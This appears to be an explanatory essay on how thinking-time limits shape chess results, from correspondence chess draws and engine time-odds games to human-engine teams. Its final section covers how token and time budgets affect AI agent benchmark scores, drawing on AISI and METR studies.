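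Players at every level have days for each move, so the time limit can't explain the difference between 62% and 95%. Blass attributes it to lower-rated players not using engines, or not running them for long. Branko Radovanović, another contributor, found support for this in some ICCF statistics, which showed no rise in draws among players rated 1800 or below even as engines improved. The draw rate seems to depend on how much engine analysis players do and whether they follow it.

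Better software only partly explains the draws in top-level play, which Ham said had been approaching 100% even before Stockfish adopted a neural network. Ozymandias counted fewer than 6,000 active players in the three years to 2021, compared with more than 10,000 in 2017, and Ham said that some grandmasters had already quit over the draws. However, entries for the preliminary round of the world championship rose from 180 in 2025 to 221 in 2026.

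### Is one hour per move enough?

If nearly every game ends in a draw, much less time might be enough. In May 2021, Blass replied to Milos that even 12 hours was unnecessary. He wrote that one hour per move "is usually enough not to lose even if the opponent ...". That is a disadvantage of 6.6 doublings in time, which is larger than the difference between 48 hours and 90 days.

Jacques Ress, an ICCF international master, agreed in general but made an exception for difficult positions. He had needed several sessions of about three hours each to choose a move in some of them. His objection applies to a fixed hour per move, since a player who averaged one hour could use the time saved on easy moves for hard ones.

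In the 2020 thread, a contributor called Ovyron supposed, for the sake of argument, that Stockfish 11 could never lose at five days per move on the best hardware. He then asked whether the minimum time needed would be one day, 12 hours or three hours. He didn't accept that the engine was already unbeatable, arguing that an opponent with unlimited time only has to steer the game into a position that Stockfish misjudges, after which it will lose whatever it plays. Blass answered that such a path might exist even at five days per move, but that humans might be unable to find it in practice.

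Blass's one-hour rule concerns what usually happens against real opponents, and the evidence mostly supports it. Strong teams rarely beat one another, engines draw from normal openings with far less than an hour per move, and the blunder on move 41 took seconds to detect. Ovyron asked a different question, when an engine becomes unbeatable, and no number of draws can settle that. Ham believes that chess is a draw and that the best players now make no meaningful errors, but he has also seen Stockfish's evaluations "flip/flop" after long, deep searches. An opponent with 100 hours would have the best chance in positions like these.

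Both sides argue mainly from experience. In *Can the world correspondence champion beat Stockfish*, Chessqueen (2023) proposed a match in which Stockfish would have 24 hours per move, while the champion would have two days and could use any engine except Stockfish. Ham predicted that every game would be a draw, but the match remained hypothetical. The closest thing to a test in these discussions was a single game in which a correspondence master called jefk played an unassisted engine under strict restrictions, let a slight advantage slip and drew. Neither side cites a controlled match between an engine with 48 hours per move and an opponent with far more time.

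Such a match would be slow but possible. Games in the 32nd final lasted 42 moves on average. A game of that length would take 177 days if one side had one hour per move and the other had 100 hours. To show with 95% confidence that the side with one hour loses fewer than 1% of its games, a tester would need about 300 games without a loss. Those games would take 145 years on one computer, or about a year and a half on 100 computers. If the sides had 48 hours and 20 days per move, each game would last two and a half years, and 300 games would take about 760 years on one computer.

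### New tie-breaks, scores and openings

The ICCF's usual tie-breaks need decisive games to work. They compare the number of wins, then a score that gives more credit for results against successful opponents, and then the games between the tied players. The ten winners of the 33rd final each had one win, against the same opponent, and drew all their other games, so they were equal on all three measures. ICCF events also require a score above 50% for promotion to a higher stage. If everyone in a section draws every game, nobody qualifies, which may make finals even harder to fill.

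Since the strongest players seldom beat one another, one new option rewards them for predicting each other's moves. During a set phase of the game, players must send a conditional move with each move, in the form "if you reply with this, I will play that". They get a point whenever the opponent makes the predicted reply. If the game is drawn, the player with more of these points receives one tie-break point, or Black receives it if they are level. *Nachrichten vom Weltfernschachverband*, the news page of the German correspondence chess federation (BdF), lists an open tournament announced in October 2025 that uses this system.

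Deciding drawn games by how well each player predicted the opponent's replies may not separate players who rely on the same engine. In a 17-player final, everyone has Black eight times. If all the players predicted equally well, Black would get the point in every drawn game, so a final consisting only of draws would leave everyone with eight points. Predicting an opponent's reply is also a different skill from finding a better move.

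Venceslav Rutar, a retired Slovenian physicist, has proposed a finer scoring system for games. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) announced a tournament to test it as a tie-break. According to comments on the article by Rutar and other readers, a win scores 5–0, a draw in which one side has extra material 3–1, and an equal draw 2–2. The tournament was to start in November 2025, with 13 players and 78 games. Its average rating was higher than in the last three world championship finals. Nickel expected the first results to take months.

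One reader objected that extra material doesn't always mean better winning chances, and predicted that players would stop sacrificing pieces and draw even more often. Another expected longer games, because a player a pawn down in a drawn endgame would have a reason to keep trying to win it back. Rutar acknowledged that the system increases the advantage of moving first. An equal draw would then be a success for Black, which should discourage White from settling for a quiet game.

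Other proposals change the rules of chess. In *The 100 pct draw problem in ICCF (top) correspondence chess*, jefk passed on a list that included penalties for repeating positions and removing one of White's pawns. Larry Kaufman favoured penalising repetition and making stalemate a loss, but warned that in correspondence chess even ten times as many decisive games might still be a tiny percentage of the total. In 2022 a rival server, LSS, tried games in which Black couldn't castle on the king's side but a draw counted as a win for Black, so every game had a winner. Nigel Robson, a player, found White slightly easier to play but had too few results to judge.

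The ICCF could also ban engines. Its rules committee discussed a separate rated division without them, but the idea didn't win a majority, according to *Report of the Rules Director* (Doren, 2025). The 2026 rules explicitly require every rated event to allow computers.

The experiment closest to engine testing uses unbalanced openings. Ham predicted in 2021 that these would never be popular, because nobody would want to spend a year defending a bad position someone else had chosen. In 2025, the Welsh correspondence federation organised such an event with TCEC, which selected the openings. According to the ICCF page, it has two sections of seven players rated over 2500, starting in September, with the standard 50 days for 10 moves. Each player has 12 games, two against each opponent.

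In a thread started by Jouni (2025), *ICCF tries to value draws*, Harvey Williamson, a participant, welcomed the change and predicted, while the games were still in progress, that 99% of them would have a winner. Even if he is right, opponents could still finish level with one win each, as engines do when White's advantage is too large.

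## When more time changes which player is stronger

Strong human-engine teams draw nearly all their games when they have days for each move, so it is hard to tell from the results which team is better or whether the order of strength is the same as in faster games.

### Crossing budget curves

Which of two engines is stronger can depend on the time allowed per move, so a comparison needs to state that time. Suppose engine A has a rating of 3000 at one second per move and gains 60 points each time its thinking time doubles, while engine B has a rating of 2900 and gains 80 points per doubling. At one second, A leads by 100 points and should score 64% against B. Each doubling cuts the lead by 20 points, so the engines are level after five doublings, at 32 seconds per move. After ten doublings, at about 17 minutes per move, B leads by 100 points.

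If A leads by L points at the starting budget and B gains d points more than A per doubling, B catches up after L / d doublings. A small error in d can change the crossing point greatly. If A leads by 100 points at one second per move, B catches up at 32 seconds per move when d is 20, 17 minutes when d is 10, and 12 days when d is 5. Testers rarely know the gain from a doubling to within five points, so they can seldom predict a crossing from games played at short budgets.

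The curves may also never cross. Suppose both engines' gains shrink by 14% with every doubling, one of the rules that roughly fits Komodo's games against itself. If B starts out gaining 20 points more than A, its extra gains add up to at most 20 / 0.14, or 143 points. B still overtakes A, but after eight doublings instead of five. If B starts out gaining only 10 points more, the total is at most 71 points, and A stays ahead however much time both engines get.

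Rating gaps usually narrow as games get slower, partly because more games end in draws. More draws can shrink a lead almost to zero but can't reverse it. A change in which engine is stronger is therefore better evidence than a change in the gap that the two engines benefit differently from extra time.

### Engines that change places between fast and slow lists

In *Examples for engines that are relatively better at LTC* (long time control), Blass (January 2025) looked for such changes of order in the CCRL rating lists. The blitz list allows about three seconds per move in a 60-move game, and the slower list allows 22.5 seconds per move, almost three doublings more. Blass counted a lead only if it was larger than the sum of the two engines' margins of error. The table gives that sum in brackets.

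| Engines | Lead on the blitz list | Lead on the slower list |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2008b and Movei | Colossus by 65 (57) | Movei by 23 (20) |
| Colossus 2021b and Coiled 1.1 | Colossus by 74 (28) | Coiled by 37 (30) |
| Colossus 2021b and Bright 0.5c | Colossus by 52 (31) | Bright by 27 (26) |

The changes range from 79 to 111 points, so the engines that moved ahead gained roughly 27 to 38 points more per doubling than Colossus did. A difference of that size also occurred in rebel13.nl's time-odds matches, where Fruit gained 110 points more than Clover over four doublings, or 27.5 points per doubling.

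Graham Banks of CCRL pointed out that the group calculates the two lists separately. Blass replied that he was comparing the order of engines within each list, not ratings across lists. Another contributor warned that the lists are noisy, that testers had probably used different opening books, and that only tightly controlled matches could confirm the pattern. A version of Colossus also appears in all three pairs, so the cause could be a trait of that program, such as how it divides its time, or a few unusual results in its blitz games.

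Blass, who wrote Movei, was surprised by its result because he hadn't designed it for slow games. In his earlier tests against much stronger engines, Movei had needed a larger time advantage to score 50% in slow games than in fast ones. He expects a strong engine made to run 100 times slower to do relatively better in slow games, though few weak engines are like this. The slowed engine is always 6.6 doublings of thinking time behind the original, but those doublings are worth less at longer budgets. It could never overtake the original at equal times, but it could overtake other engines that gain less from thinking longer.

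### Giving an old engine more time

Games with time odds, in which one side gets more thinking time, show how far extra search can make up for older software. In a November 2025 game, Stockfish 1.9.1 (released in 2011) had two hours and Stockfish 17.1 (released in 2025) had one minute. Both ran on 12 processor threads without an opening book. The newer version won in 80 moves with milliseconds left on its clock.

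On CCRL's slower list, version 17.1 was 496 points ahead when both versions used four threads. An advantage of 120 to 1 is 6.9 doublings, which would have to be worth an average of 72 points each to make the two level. A doubling isn't worth the same to both versions, though. Compared with that list's pace, version 17.1 gave up 4.9 doublings and version 1.9.1 gained only two. Stockfish 14 never gained more than 38 points from a doubling in rebel13.nl's matches. If version 17.1 lost 38 points for each doubling it gave up, it would still be 310 points ahead. Version 1.9.1 would then have to gain 155 points from each of its two doublings to draw level, and even Fruit never gained more than 124. This estimate applies gains from self-play to different engines, but it makes the new version a clear favourite.

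A single game adds very little evidence about which player is stronger. If two players are equally strong and draw half their games, each wins a given game 25% of the time. At the same draw rate, a player who is 100 points weaker would still win about 11% of the time.

Luck can affect the result of a single game, as the losing move here, a pawn advance on move 28, shows. Version 1.9.1 spent 235 seconds on it and scored the position as level. When its operator ran the same search again with 12 threads, it found a better move in 208 seconds. Parallel threads don't run in exactly the same order each time, so two searches of equal length can end with different moves. On someone else's computer, with six threads, the engine still chose the losing move after almost eight minutes, but had switched to another by the time it finished the next depth, at 54 minutes.

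The Stockfish developers' long matches between versions 14 and 17 are far better evidence. Version 14 needed a larger multiple of version 17's time to match it in slower games than in very fast ones. Those results don't suggest that version 14 would catch up if both had equal time.

### A small network against a large one

Braun compares his full neural network with the small one he trained to imitate it, at equal numbers of visits. The small network trailed by 417 points at 10,000 visits per move and by 378 at 100,000. The gap may not have narrowed, because the difference is only 39 points and each of the four ratings has a margin of error of about 50. Even if the gap kept closing by 39 points with every tenfold increase in visits, the small network would need almost ten more tenfold increases to catch up.

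In two of his earlier trials with small networks, Braun compared the two sides at equal computation as well as at equal visits. One small network trailed its larger model by 176 points when both had 25 visits per move, and by 258 when both had 250. The gap grew because the larger network's better first guesses also made its searches more productive. When the small network had 58 visits to the larger one's 25, which required roughly equal computation, it trailed by 38 points.

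The second small network was 13 times smaller than the larger network it was modeled on. It trailed by 291 points when both made 64 visits. With equal time, it could make 186 visits to the larger network's 64, and it trailed by 166 points. It drew level only at 850 visits, which used as much arithmetic as the larger network's 64 but took over four times as long, because search also involves other work. The size of the lead therefore depends on whether the two sides get equal visits, equal time or equal arithmetic, so any claim that one budget curve crosses another has to specify the unit.

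### Nickel against Hydra

A human-engine team should be weaker than a lone engine at one second per move, when the person can only interfere. With hours or days, the person has time to compare engines, question their choices and try other ideas. If people add anything, the team should overtake a lone engine at some time budget.

The best-known test at correspondence pace began on 16 September 2004, when the correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel started two games against Hydra, a chess machine in Abu Dhabi that used special-purpose chips to examine positions. The version he faced, Hydra Chimera, examined about 40 million positions a second. Nickel could use the engines and databases that correspondence players normally use. He writes in *Nickel – Hydra* that each side had 20 days for the game plus two days per move.

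Hydra resigned the first game on 29 March 2005, after 194 days and 43 moves. It lost the second on time on 4 May, after 230 days and 54 moves, in an already hopeless position. Both games averaged between 50 and 55 hours for each player's move, close to the 48-hour pace rarely used in engine testing.

Sources give different scores for the match because only some include a later third game. ChessBase's *GM Arno Nickel*, an interview from June 2005, gives the score as 2–0 and says that the Hydra team was ready to play two more games. Nickel then drew a third game against a faster, 32-processor version of Hydra. That game lasted five months and ended in December 2005. The profile *Arno Nickel* on chessgames.com gives the score as 2½–½.

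Nickel told ChessBase that extra speed meant nothing in quiet positions, because deeper calculation would not correct the machine once it had the wrong idea. The newer Hydra could examine 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. The older version lost both games even though it could examine almost 7 trillion positions in 48 hours, 192 times as many, if its operators let it run the whole time.

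The second game supports Nickel's argument less well than he suggests. Hydra offered a draw on move 39, in a level endgame, and Nickel declined because he thought spectators would want to see how the two sides handled it. In *Hydra*, Nickel marks Hydra's king move three moves later as the decisive mistake. A different king move would have drawn, by a line he follows for 27 plies, until both sides have a new queen. Hydra searched about 18 plies on average in its tournament games. Schröder says that each extra ply used to multiply the work by three or four, so searching 192 times as many positions would have added only about four or five plies. The saving line may have been beyond Hydra's search horizon. By comparison, Stockfish 17 needs only a few million nodes to reach depth 27 from the starting position.

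The first game fits his view better. Hydra played several plausible but passive moves in a complicated middlegame and drifted into a lost position. But with only three games, Nickel would have had an 11% chance of scoring at least 2½ points even if the two sides had been equally strong and each game had a 50% chance of being drawn.

Hydra did much better at ordinary tournament speed. In June 2005, it beat Michael Adams, then ranked seventh in the world, by 5½–½, although Nickel had predicted that Adams could draw the match. Nickel had an engine and Adams did not, so the difference in time may not fully explain why the machine was ahead at a few minutes per move and the human was ahead at two days.

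### The freestyle tournaments

In freestyle chess, players may use any help, including engines, databases and other people. It grew out of "advanced chess", which Garry Kasparov launched in June 1998 with a match against Veselin Topalov in which both players used engines. The largest freestyle events were the eight PAL/CSS tournaments, held online from 2005 to 2008. Their time limits ranged from 60 minutes per player plus 15 seconds per move to 90 minutes plus 30 seconds. In a game of 60 moves, this gives each player an average of 75 seconds to two minutes per move.

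Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Stephen Zackery, won the first tournament with the help of engines, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Hydra entered twice, once on its own and once with a human operator who could intervene. It scored 3½ out of 8 alone and 4 with the operator, and neither entry reached the quarter-finals. In April 2006, Hydra won the second tournament by a full point, using all 64 of its processors, but two months later it tied for fifth.

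Nickel told ChessBase that every engine playing without human advice had struggled in the first tournament, including Shredder, Fritz and Junior on strong computers. He thought they probably wouldn't have struggled in games of 15 minutes or less, so he believed that a team overtakes a lone engine somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour per game. The organisers didn't run the same event at both speeds to test this.

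Engines playing alone were competitive again by 2017. In that year's Ultimate Challenge, a freestyle tournament with $20,000 in prizes, an engine called Zor came first and the best human-engine team came third.

### Comparing the quality of the moves

Results in a few tournaments depend heavily on luck and on who enters. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, compared the moves instead. For *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he used Stockfish 4 (released in August 2013) to search positions from freestyle, computer and correspondence events to a depth of 19 plies. The study covers 4,374 performances of at least 100 moves each.

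Regan used three measures of quality. The first was the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice. The second was the average error per move, where the error is how much lower Stockfish scored the move played than its own choice. The third was the same error adjusted for how far ahead or behind the player was, because both people and engines make larger errors in lopsided positions. He left out positions where one side was ahead by more than three pawns.

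For the years 2005 to 2008, Regan compared 850 freestyle performances with about the same number by engines alone. Equally good groups would each have filled about half the top places. Ranked by move matching, freestyle teams took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100, but they were slightly behind the engines on both measures of error.

Much of the engines' good results on the error measures came from one set of matches run by the testing group CEGT. The engines had more time in those matches, averaging three minutes per move (40 moves in two hours), while freestyle teams had at most two. When Regan added computer events from the five years after the freestyle series ended, the error measures moved closer to parity. He noted that including newer and stronger programs biases the comparison against the older freestyle teams.

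Regan's 2010 study used the engine Rybka 3, which might have favoured the moves of freestyle teams because many of them had used earlier versions of Rybka. He fixed this problem by switching to Stockfish 4, which existed only as an ancestor called Glaurung during the freestyle series. The new analysis still took under 20 seconds for most moves, far less than the players had. Regan defended this by comparing the engine to a net that can measure the density of particles in water even if most of them slip through.

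Analysis by Stockfish 4 at 19 plies may work for measuring average quality, but it isn't suited to finding what people add. If a team found a strong move that the engine underrated at that depth, the team would do worse on all three measures. A high share of matching moves may also mean only that the teams followed their engines closely. The study shows that freestyle teams played at about the level of the best engines of their time, but it can't separate the person's contribution from the engine's.

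### A plan that took 37 moves

Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd correspondence world championship, argues that people still contribute plans too long for an engine to find. His main example, which he describes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), is his game against Sergey Osipov of Russia in the final.

Edwards chose an opening that leads to locked pawns, where neither side can break through quickly. He planned to make Black push a pawn from b6 to b3. With the queenside closed, he would move his king there, put both rooks on the g-file and push his g-pawn to open the kingside. He thought Black would have no defence.

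Edwards could get Osipov to push a pawn only by creating threats that the push would answer. After Black moved a pawn on move 33, neither side moved a pawn or captured anything for 37 moves. Edwards spent that time moving his pieces to better squares while Osipov waited. On move 71, Edwards retreated a bishop to d1, where it joined a knight in attacking a black pawn on a4. Osipov protected it by pushing another pawn to b5.

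The next push, to b4, would have taken longer still. Edwards believed he could force it, but only after more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Osipov could have waited and claimed a draw under the 50-move rule. Edwards instead opened the position another way, and the game ended in a draw after 119 moves.

In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (2023), Edwards writes that he ran engines for five days or more on every move of this manoeuvre, using two servers that could examine nearly 100 million positions a second. The engines gave more than a dozen moves the same score from low depth to high. Edwards concludes that they could neither find nor judge the plan, although they helped him choose the best square for each piece.

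### Could a current engine find it?

The push to b5 came 76 plies after Black's previous pawn move. If Stockfish 17's node count kept growing at the rate measured up to depth 50, reaching depth 76 would take about 113 billion nodes, or roughly 20 minutes on Edwards's servers. Depth itself is therefore not the obstacle.

A 76-ply search leaves out nearly every sequence of that length. If White has 12 equally good moves at each turn, 38 turns give about 10^41 ways to shuffle the pieces, before counting Black's replies. Many of these lead to the same positions, but far too many remain to search them all. An engine uses scores to select which moves to search more deeply, so equal scores give it no basis for favouring one manoeuvre over another. Edwards had a target position in mind and could work backwards from it.

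The target may not have been worth reaching, since the game was drawn and the 50-move rule blocked the plan as Edwards describes it. If the position was a draw all along, the engines correctly gave so many moves the same score. Edwards's account shows that he had a plan the engines didn't display, but not that they missed a win.

Current engines could help settle this without searching 76 plies. A tester could set up the position that Edwards wanted, with Black's pawn on b3 and White's pieces in place, and have Stockfish play both sides many times. If White wins, the tester can go back to positions with the pawn on b4 and then b5, and look for the point where Black can draw. If Black draws from the target position, the plan had little value.

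A game that Edwards won against Evgeny Lobanov in 2017 is a better example of a person finding something that engines missed. On move 12, Edwards played a bishop move that seems to lose a knight. The move prepares a sacrifice eight plies later, when White gives up the bishop for an attack on the black king. According to Edwards, engines rejected the bishop move for days. When he started them from the position after the sacrifice, they confirmed, at very high depth, that White was winning.

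Starting a search eight plies later cuts the time needed by a factor of only 5.6 at Stockfish 17's rate, or about two and a half doublings. That can't fully explain why the engines missed the move for days. They probably missed it because it looked bad early in the search, so they spent much less time on it from then on. Edwards changed how they spent their time by making them search that line.

Both players chose their moves before Stockfish adopted a neural network, and current engines may find the bishop move quickly. Edwards treats the game as part of an earlier period. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, he writes that long manoeuvres behind fixed pawns may now be human players' main hope.

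### Do people still add anything?

Edwards says that the best correspondence players choose their own moves rather than leaving the choice to their computers. They pick openings that keep many pieces on the board, avoid forced lines that an engine can steer to a draw, and re-examine moves the engine has rejected. When an engine gives several moves almost the same score, he sees no reason to play the one listed first. If those moves really are equal, a player can choose the one that sets the opponent the most problems without giving anything up.

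Edwards's results in the final only weakly support this. One of his two wins came from a clerical error, and the other was against the player who lost 13 games. He tied on points with Osipov and two others and won the title by a quarter of a point on the first tie-break that separated them. He says that in three of his games with Black, the computer found the way to a draw because his opponents had chosen lines that made this easy.

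A player can be much stronger overall and still be worse at one part of the game. Engines, for example, have long misjudged fortresses that a club player recognises. So a plan isn't necessarily bad just because a player far stronger than any human would never consider it. Some people argue that it is, in support of the opposing view that a person now contributes little or nothing and that anyone with money to spend should buy more computers.

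A more careful version of this argument is that people can sometimes improve on an engine's choice, but extra search would improve it just as much. Edwards himself gives some evidence for this. He writes that Russian players could not get high-performance computers because of sanctions, and gives this as the main reason their team finished near the bottom of the Correspondence Olympiad. If strong players do badly without good hardware, hardware must matter a great deal. But this doesn't show that hardware can replace the player, since both could be necessary. Osipov, also from Russia, still finished level with Edwards in the final.

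The survival of correspondence chess doesn't prove that players improve on their engines' moves, though some people argue that players who added nothing would notice and stop. People also play for enjoyment, and a winner who simply copied an engine's moves would have good reason not to mention it. The ICCF may allow engines only because it can't enforce a ban.

People also make mistakes that an engine would not, such as entering the wrong move or overruling a correct choice, so their net contribution could be negative. The near-universal draws in top correspondence events don't show whether humans help. Two perfect engines would draw, and so would two teams whose human members each improved on an engine that was already good enough to draw.

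### An experiment that would settle the question

If anyone thinks a laptop running Stockfish could draw with correspondence players, Edwards challenges them to prove it. A fair test would be a match between human-engine teams and the same engine playing alone. Both sides would need the same software, hardware and computing time per move, and the lone engine's operator would always have to play its top-ranked move. The games should start from unbalanced openings to reduce draws, with each side playing both colours.

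Suppose the person adds 20 Elo points to the team and half the games end in draws. The team's expected score is then 52.9%, and that advantage equals two standard errors after about 600 games. At two hours per move, a game of 42 moves lasts a week. A hundred players, each with one computer shared by both sides, could finish all 600 games in six weeks. At 48 hours per move, the same match would take two years and nine months. Organisers should therefore start with shorter budgets, such as one minute, ten minutes and two hours, and see whether the team's advantage grows with the budget.

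A second set of games would test whether hardware can replace the person. The lone engine would get twice the team's computing time, then four times, then eight, until it scored 50% against the team. If it drew level at twice the time, the person would add as much strength as one doubling of computing time, and a second computer could replace them. If the required multiple rose as the team's own computing time increased, the person's contribution would be getting harder to match with more search.

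## How token and time limits change the scores of AI agents

A chess engine uses nearly all its thinking time to examine positions, whereas an AI agent divides its tokens and time between reasoning, using tools, checking its work and trying again. A limit can cut any of these short.

### Where the tokens go

An agent works in steps. At each step, the model writes some reasoning and then a command, such as one to run a program. The surrounding software carries out the command and adds the output to a record of the run, which the model reads before it writes the next step.

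A total token budget counts what the model reads as well as what it writes, so rereading this record can take up most of the budget. If each step adds 500 tokens to the record, then after n steps the model has processed 500 + 1,000 + … + 500n = 250 × n × (n + 1) tokens. That is about 640,000 tokens after 50 steps and 15.7 million after 250. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) estimated similar totals for SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, with 473,000 tokens for a limit of 50 steps and 16 million for a limit of 250. Five times as many steps therefore took about 34 times as many tokens.

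The record also has to fit into the model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once. When the record gets too long, the software can have the model replace the older steps with a summary. McFadyen and colleagues did this at 130,000 tokens. A summary lets the run continue and keeps the number of tokens the model reads at each step from growing, but it may leave out something the model needs later.

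A limit on reasoning doesn't always control how much a model reasons. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested several models with requested limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens on average at every setting. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 437, 575 and 620 tokens, and DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the lowest limit in 79% of calls. A graph of GPT-5.1's scores against the requested limit wouldn't measure the effect of longer reasoning, because the model's average reasoning length stayed about the same.

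*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) stopped agents after 5 million tokens, and many ran out before they had submitted their work. Some produced much better solutions when the experimenters removed the limit, but most still fell well short of what the task required. A score under a fixed limit therefore partly measures how well an agent manages its budget.

### How agents differ from chess engines

An agent with a larger budget, like an engine with more time, can find and correct a choice that looked good at first. But an engine can examine a bad move without playing it, while an agent often has to take a step to learn whether it works. If the agent overwrites a file it needed, it has to continue the run from that state.

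An engine has an evaluation function that scores any position it reaches, but an AI agent may have no equivalent. An agent working on software can run tests and continue until they pass, while an agent answering a medical question may have only its own judgement of whether a second answer is better than the first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that extra computation helps most where agents can check their work, and little where feedback is weak or absent.

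Agents are also scored differently from chess engines. In chess, the opponent may also get more time, and draws can hide an improvement. An agent's tasks don't get harder when its budget grows, so testers can simply count how many it solves.

### What larger budgets added

McFadyen and colleagues at AISI compared budgets for 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Their main experiment tested six of these, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 series, on five benchmarks. For two cybersecurity benchmarks, they used results that AISI had already collected in a similar way from an overlapping set of models.

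In the main experiment, each model attempted every task five times in each of two conditions. In one condition, the software reported after each submission whether the answer was correct, and the run ended at the first correct answer. In the other, the software only confirmed that it had saved the answer, and the model could keep revising it. Both conditions allowed up to 999 submissions. A separate model ended a run early if it classified at least three submissions in a row as essentially the same.

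The table compares scores at the largest commonly used budget with scores at the study's enlarged budget. The last column shows the average gain in score per doubling of the budget.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget, tokens | Enlarged budget, tokens | Gain, percentage points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
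| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench both gained 0.3 points, although the budget for HealthBench grew 625-fold and the budget for SWE-Bench Pro less than doubled. TerminalBench gained little in total because its budget grew by only 37%, but its gain per doubling was close to that of FrontierMath. Scores on software tasks do rise with the budget when the budget is smaller. According to AISI, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The usual tests of these tasks already allow enough tokens to capture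 most of that gain.

The two large averages are uncertain because the gains on both benchmarks varied greatly from model to model. FrontierMath also had only 12 tasks, so solving one more raises a score by more than eight points. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without.

McFadyen and colleagues also checked whether the curves were still rising at the enlarged budget. They called a curve flat if the last doubling of the budget added less than about 0.3 points. By that standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, but all six had levelled off on HealthBench before reaching 16,000 tokens. These results apply to one simple agent design, and a different design might make better use of the same tokens.

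### Credit for any correct answer

The scoring rule ensures that these curves never fall. After t tokens, run i has the score

S_i(t) = s_i if t ≥ κ_i, and 0 otherwise

where s_i is the best score of any submission in the run and κ_i is the number of tokens used when the model first achieved it. The benchmark's curve is the average over all runs. Suppose a model without feedback submits a wrong answer after 1 million tokens, a correct one after 3 million and another wrong one after 5 million. It gets full credit from 3 million tokens onwards, even though its final answer is wrong.

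This rule measures whether a model can produce a correct answer, but a user also needs the model to recognise which answer is correct. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or only the last submission in the runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. Solve rates didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models kept their correct answers. In a small pilot, using a language model to select the best submission recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

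Repeated submissions added between 6.4 points on FrontierMath and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct and 9.3 when it wasn't. In real use, software tests can provide this feedback, but nobody can provide it for a question whose answer is unknown.

Keeping only the best result can also make measurement error look like progress. METR (2026) ran agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Training times vary by chance, so an agent that tries many changes will sometimes record a faster time without improving anything. The best times recorded by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 kept improving during their runs, but when METR retested their final programs, neither was faster than the starting version. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did make real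 improvements, though smaller than their original times showed.

A curve taken from long runs may also differ from the results of separate tests at each budget. In another article, METR (2026) points out that an agent may plan differently if it is told its token limit. With a limit of 10 million tokens, it might use the first million to explore, while with a limit of one million it might submit a simple solution at once. The long run would then understate what the agent could achieve with a million tokens. METR doesn't know how large this effect is in practice.

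### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

More reasoning can lower the score if only the final answer counts. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, cut off models' reasoning after each step and made them answer immediately. This showed when a model first reached the correct answer and whether it kept that answer to the end. On MMStar, a set of questions about images, the model VL-Rethinker had the correct answer at some point for 76.7% of questions but gave it as its final answer for only 63.0%. The average difference across all models and benchmarks was almost 10 points.

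Some of this difference is luck, because a model that keeps switching between multiple-choice options will sometimes land on the correct one. But luck is unlikely to be the main cause, because models lost correct answers more often on open questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), where lucky guesses are more likely. Most of the tests used small, openly available models that reason about images, although the effect also appeared in text-only models.

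Making models stop sooner cut unnecessary reasoning by up to half, but the models still lost correct answers. Stopping at the best moment would require verifying that the answer was correct.

On other tasks, longer reasoning makes little difference. Kraishan gave models two versions of 30 management decisions that differed only in a detail that should not affect the choice, such as an irrelevant number. More reasoning didn't reliably make the models less sensitive to these details. Telling them to restate the numbers before answering reduced the influence of the irrelevant number in all five cases tested, but five cases are too few to establish the effect.

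An agent can also use a large budget to refine a poor plan. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), agents tried to improve other language models by training them. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, the trained model's score rose by 51.8 points during the first half of the agent's budget and by 9.8 points during the second half. On a harder mathematics benchmark, about 14 million extra tokens led to one more solved problem, which could have been chance. The agents spent the extra tokens adjusting their original strategy, although the task required a different one.

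### Why newer models gain more

Newer models usually benefit more from large budgets because they keep making progress for longer. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, many older models soon lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens mostly added cost.

How much a higher step limit helps an agent depends on how often the agent makes mistakes it can't recover from. In a simple model, suppose an older agent makes such a mistake in 1% of its steps. It will finish a 100-step task 37% of the time and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time. A newer agent that makes these mistakes in only 0.1% of its steps will finish the same tasks 90% and 61% of the time. Raising the limit from 100 steps to 500 therefore hardly helps the older agent, but it lets the newer one finish many tasks that the lower limit would have cut short.

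McFadyen and colleagues broke the improvement between models down into reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs. For those tasks, reliability is the share of runs that succeed, and efficiency is the number of output tokens a successful run uses.

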